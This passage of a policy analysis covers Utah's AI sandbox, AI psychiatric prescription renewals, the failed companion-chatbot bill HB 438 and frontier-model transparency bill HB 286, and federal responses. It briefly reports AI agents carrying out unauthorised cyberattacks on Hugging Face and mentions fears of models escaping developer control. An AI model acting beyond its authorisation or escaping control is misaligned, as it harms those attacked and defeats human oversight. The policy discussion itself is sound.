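A ban immediately protects patients from bad AI therapy but makes it harder to find out whether good AI therapy is possible. Barkley's argument therefore depends on permissive states finding this out, and ElizaChat's missing results weaken it. Even under a ban, someone must still decide when supportive conversation becomes therapy, which is the problem ElizaChat brought to Utah.

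### Psychiatric prescriptions

Utah's policy diverged further from Illinois's in March 2026, when Utah signed its agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants. The limits on Doctronic's system also apply to Legion Health's, and the Utah Department of Commerce additionally rules out antipsychotics. The AI must pass the case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human.

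Brent Kious, a psychiatrist at the University of Utah, argued in Health Tech World's *Startup cleared to use AI for prescribing psychiatric meds* that there should be more transparency, science and rigorous testing before the state asks patients to trust such a system. Legion replied that the pilot was essential to expanding access, and said the company would report to regulators monthly and keep pharmacists closely involved.

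The state estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to behavioural health care. Most of the benefit to them would be indirect, because the AI can directly help only people who already have a prescription. It might keep some of those people from running out of medication. It could also save clinicians time, but that would improve access only if they used the time to see new patients.

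Legion's safeguards are stricter than Doctronic's original ones. Legion's AI must agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's early figures would have fallen short of the first threshold. Legion could still pass with up to four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. A missed suicide risk and a minor dispute over a harmless renewal count equally in an agreement rate, so the state would need to look at each disagreement as well as the total.

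### Companion chatbots and HB 438

HB 452 leaves a large gap because an app sold as a friend or romantic partner can fall outside its definition of a mental-health chatbot, even if a teenager confides in it as they would in a therapist. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former Google employee, tried to close the gap in 2026 with HB 438, the Companion Chatbot Safety Act. He told Deseret News (2026) that he had met parents whose children had formed deep attachments to chatbots, including one parent whose child had been talked through suicide by a chatbot.

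The bill grew out of the AI office's recommendations, which counts against the view that the office exists only to remove rules. Boyd told a Senate committee that the bill targeted chatbots that simulate a relationship and depend on keeping users engaged, rather than ones that help with a task.

As introduced, HB 438 required suppliers to arrange independent evaluations of their safety protocols and report publicly on how well they worked. The Better Utah Institute's summary of the final version mentions neither duty. What remained was still substantial:

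- Chatbots could not encourage suicide or self-harm, and had to direct users who expressed such thoughts to crisis resources.
- Operators had to remind minors every three hours that they were talking to an AI, and encourage breaks. An earlier version required hourly reminders from chatbots that simulate intimate relationships.
- Parents would get tools to set time limits or disable access.
- Operators could not sell minors' data, or aim advertisements at them, without parental consent.

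House Speaker Mike Schultz promised to move forward with the bill "for sure", according to Deseret News' *Utah Legislature responds to Trump administration letter* (2026). The House passed it 68 to 1 on 20 February. The Senate rejected it 15 to 12 on 5 March, though Cullimore had expected senators to support it.

Citizen Portal's *Votes at a glance* (2026), an AI-written summary of the session, reports that opponents feared the definition would cover tools for education and mental-health access. A technology trade group had earlier told the Senate committee that several provisions were unclear and too prescriptive. Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute had objected to Fiefia's plans more broadly, arguing that they blamed AI for deeper problems and relied on the experience of a few unrepresentative users. The worry about the definition has some merit, since a supportive school chatbot also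 builds a kind of relationship with its users. But ElizaChat's distributor says the app aims to get pupils off the system and talking to people they trust, so a test based on engagement could in principle distinguish it from the chatbots the definition is meant to cover.

Libertas does not appear to have taken a public position on HB 452 or HB 438. Its general point that officials vet sandbox applicants offers little reassurance about companion chatbots, because a company that needs no waiver to sell one has no reason to apply.

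## What the sandbox does about frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable AI models, such as those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Safety advocates fear that one could help someone make a biological weapon, or could itself carry out a cyberattack without human direction or escape its developer's control. Utah's sandbox does very little about these dangers. Its defenders can reply that legislators created it for a different purpose and that Congress should handle frontier safety.

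### What a waiver can reach

A company enters the sandbox only if it wants relief from a state rule. Utah has no rule that makes frontier developers plan for catastrophic risks, so they have nothing to ask the office to waive. A careless developer would have even less reason to volunteer for audits and monthly reports.

An agreement would also cover the wrong activity, because the Utah Legislature's sandbox statute offers relief only for using or deploying AI in the state. Officials can stop Doctronic's system from renewing prescriptions in Utah, but they get no control over how a developer in California trains a model, guards it against theft or uses it internally before release.

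Pilots also work best when mistakes are small and reversible. Officials could drop flecainide from Doctronic's list after clinicians objected, but they could not learn in the same way from a model that had helped someone release a pathogen.

These limits apply to the mitigation agreements, not to everything the office does. The office also chooses AI topics to study and recommends laws, so it could examine frontier models without waiting for an applicant. But its first report was on mental health, and the other topics state leaders have listed for it, such as insurance, deepfakes and data privacy, mostly concern everyday uses of AI.

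### Whether this is Utah's job

The state never promised more than this. Governor Spencer Cox and Margaret Busse, who runs Utah's Department of Commerce, described the programme as voluntary in *Utah Has Found the Right Middle Ground on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They wrote that the office should address the effects of AI while "steering clear of mandates on how AI systems are created and developed". Senator Cullimore, who sponsored the law that created the office, told Deseret News that Utah wants a "super light touch" on AI development.

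This is a fair defence of the sandbox. A programme for testing health products has not failed just because it doesn't cover model training. But the defence implies that protection against catastrophic risk has to come from somewhere else.

Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute has argued in the Yale Journal on Regulation that states should not regulate frontier models. Developers cannot afford a separate training run for each of 50 states, so one state's rules would shape the model that everyone else gets. The argument is strong against state rules on how to train a model but weaker against a duty to disclose, because a developer can publish one safety plan for the whole country. Utah considered a disclosure bill in 2026.

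### HB 286, the AI Transparency Act

Representative Fiefia, who also sponsored the companion-chatbot bill, introduced HB 286 in January. The bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), defined a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties applied to frontier-model developers with at least $500 million in revenue the previous year. It treated a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

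A large developer would have had to:

- publish and follow a public safety plan, describing how it tests for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft
- publish and follow a child protection plan, if it runs a chatbot that minors are likely to use and that has at least a million monthly users
- publish summaries of its risk assessments before releasing a new or substantially modified model
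- report safety incidents to the Office of AI Policy within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if a critical incident puts lives at imminent risk
- send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of frontier models, normally every three months
- give employees an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company

Employees who suffered retaliation for reporting a danger could sue for reinstatement, double back pay and damages. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for each later one. The higher figure would be 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

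HB 286 would have reached much further than the sandbox, since it applied to companies that had not volunteered and to models they had not yet released. It was still modest, because each company would write its own plan and choose its own danger thresholds, and the state could not block a release. Cabrera (2026) reported in *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans* that Fiefia told legislators he had already removed a mandatory third-party audit and the creation of safety standards from the bill.

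### The bill's supporters and their poll

Two AI safety groups, the Secure AI Project and Encode AI, backed the bill from the start. The Utah Parent Teacher Association also supported it. On 27 January a House committee voted unanimously to recommend it.

The two safety groups also paid Public Opinion Strategies to poll Utah voters that month. More than 90% of respondents supported each component of the bill, according to Deseret News, and 71% worried that the state would regulate AI too little. The launch announcement, Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, said that 90% of voters "support the bill", but the finding it cited was support for requiring developers to adopt safety protocols. Voters can favour that requirement without endorsing the bill's definitions or accepting its costs.

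Other surveys suggest the poll was right about the direction of opinion. The Institute for Family Studies found that more than 70% of Utah voters wanted AI companies to face serious liability if their systems did grave harm, according to an opinion article in Deseret News that defended the bill. A survey for the Sutherland Institute, reported in Utah Policy's *Guest opinion*, found a milder mood that combined cautious optimism with personal responsibility.

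### Why Libertas opposed it

WritingPartners' *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a page tracking organisations' positions, lists the Libertas Institute as opposed to HB 286. Its reasons appear in a short statement titled "HB 286: Government Overreach in AI Development", which a user named Sean Urwin posted on the same website on 10 February. Urwin probably did not write it, because the text is unsigned, states that "Libertas Institute opposes" the bill, and follows the format of the unsigned entries in the *Libertas Legislation Tracker* from an earlier session. It is reasonable to treat the statement as Libertas's own position, but its individual author is unknown.

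In the statement, which appears in WritingPartners' *H.B. 286 Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), Libertas accepted that legislators were right to care about safety and children. It objected to the method:

- Developers facing heavy paperwork and large fines would delay useful updates, filter anything controversial or avoid Utah, leaving families with fewer tools for learning and mental health.
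- The bill would compel companies to publish accounts of their internal judgements about risk.
- Terms such as "severe emotional distress" and "material modification" were too vague for penalties of this size, so companies would protect themselves by restricting minors.
- Utah does better when it targets real harms, sets clear duties and leaves room to experiment.

Libertas wanted standards based on outcomes that did not single out a technology.

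The complaint about vagueness has some merit. The bill did not define severe emotional distress, and a company with millions of young users would have to decide which conversations met the test. The cautious choice would often be to block sensitive subjects. The phrase "material modification" is a smaller problem because the bill mainly used it for changes to a company's published plan. After such a change, the company would have to republish the plan within 30 days and give its reasons.

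Fiefia answered the charge of overreach by saying the bill contained "no content mandates, no government pre-approval, no micromanaging algorithms". He said companies had already committed to safety measures and the state was asking them to publish these. He also said the bill "doesn't touch development", which went too far. A company would have had to follow its plan for securing unreleased models and using them internally, although the bill set no rules on how to train them.

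The warning that developers might leave Utah is also hard to believe for the catastrophic-risk rules. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, a newsletter article defending HB 286, points out that the bill largely copied California's SB 53, a 2025 law with the same revenue threshold, and that New York had passed a similar law. Developers would gain little by leaving Utah if they had to publish much the same plan elsewhere. The article adds that the bill let the office adopt alternative procedures if equivalent federal reporting rules appeared.

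TechNet, a network of technology executives, told the committee that the bill went well beyond the California and New York laws. It also said the bill wrongly combined child safety, which depends on the finished product, with technical rules for frontier models. That is a sensible objection to the drafting, and legislators could have met it by splitting the bill in two.

A larger gap in Libertas's statement is that it discusses learning tools, mental health and teenagers but not weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Libertas prefers rules based on outcomes, which makes sense for frequent, limited harms because officials can count them and adjust the rules. But a rule based on the outcome of a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it. Libertas could argue that the risk is too remote to justify the cost of regulation, or that only Congress should deal with it, but the statement makes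 neither argument.

Some conservatives disagreed with Libertas about what limited government requires. Justin Haskins of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* that conservatives should not confuse limited government with "no rules for the biggest players".

### The White House letter

On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Cullimore, the Senate majority leader, a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. It gave no legal reason and named no provision. According to a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop*, White House officials had also urged Fiefia in several conversations to drop the bill, and offered no changes that would make it acceptable.

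President Trump had signed an order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. His AI adviser, David Sacks, had said the administration would not push back on laws protecting children. Supporters of HB 286 accused the White House of breaking that promise, because the bill included a child protection plan. About a week after the memo, Cox said publicly that states must have a role in regulating AI.

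The full House never voted on HB 286. Members "circled" it (set it aside on the floor calendar) and returned it to the Rules Committee on 3 March, according to the Better Utah Institute's tracker. The bill died when the session closed on 6 March.

KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* blames federal pressure. That pressure is probably a large part of the explanation, but the memo cannot be all of it, because WritingPartners already listed the bill as circled on 10 February, two days before the memo's date. Cullimore had also said in January that the bill needed work because it might influence how companies build future models. Still, the private calls to Fiefia may have begun before the House set the bill aside, so the order of events does not rule out White House pressure.

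Some opponents of HB 286 argued that the sandbox was a better option. In a newspaper column that WritingPartners reposted, Renae Cowley wrote that the bill was "not mission-critical" and that Utah needed more of the cooperation found in its AI office. She and her co-author disclosed that they represented companies and organisations with interests in the issues they discussed. Her argument would be stronger if the sandbox could do what HB 286 was meant to do.

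Fiefia said he would keep working with industry to refine the approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier-model rules up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones close to industry practice had become law. HB 286 failed even though it was modest.

### Cox's appeal to Congress

On 14 September 2026 Cox asked Congress for a national framework for frontier AI. He wanted safety incident reporting by developers, protection for employees who raise concerns, independent evaluations of the most advanced models, and a ban on selling necessary components to China, according to KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*. He said he was not seeking a moratorium.

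Cox had been alarmed by cyberattacks that AI agents carried out without authorisation on Hugging Face, a machine-learning platform. Utah's mitigation agreements, all with health and wellness companies, could not have prevented those attacks.

Two of Cox's requests, incident reports and whistleblower protection, were in HB 286. The third, independent evaluation, resembles the audit that Fiefia had removed to make the bill more acceptable. Cox did not say that the sandbox had failed, and his appeal fits the view that frontier safety is Congress's responsibility. But he was asking for mandatory rules on development, which the sandbox cannot provide. His emphasis had also changed since 2025, when he and Busse wrote about "existential concerns" mainly while warning against overreach.

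Trump rejected the idea. He said the government already had enough power over AI companies, and he called concerns about AI a "HOAX" (Gehrke, 2026, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*). Senate Majority Leader John Thune was open to "light touch" regulation. If Utah leaves frontier safety to Congress and Congress does nothing, Utah residents depend on other states' laws and on companies' voluntary promises.

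### Taking the sandbox to Washington

Other politicians want Congress to copy the sandbox itself. In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let a White House office temporarily waive federal rules for AI developers. Chris Koopman, the Abundance Institute's chief executive, considers the bill a sign of Utah's influence.

The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* condemns the bill as an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation. This criticism applies more strongly to the bill than to Utah's sandbox, because federal waivers could affect the whole country. The bill relaxes existing rules, so it would not by itself create the reporting duties or evaluations that Cox wants.

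Representative Mike Kennedy of Utah proposed in April 2026 that the administration adopt his state's model in its national AI policy, according to PYMNTS's *Utah Wants to Solve Washington's AI Deadlock. Here's How* (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network replied that any national framework must be at least as strong as the protections states already have. That condition matters because the administration wanted the same legislation to override state AI laws. A federal sandbox that replaced California's disclosure law would reduce oversight of frontier models.

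Kennedy does not appear to have turned his proposal into a bill. Congress has considered more direct approaches. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft released in June, the Great American AI Act, would require twice-yearly audits of four leading developers but freeze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours. The freeze could block a revived HB 286, but probably not Utah's sandbox, which deals with how companies use AI.

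Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released principles in October that include a federal role in testing. The SANDBOX Act has not become law, and Cruz would have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.
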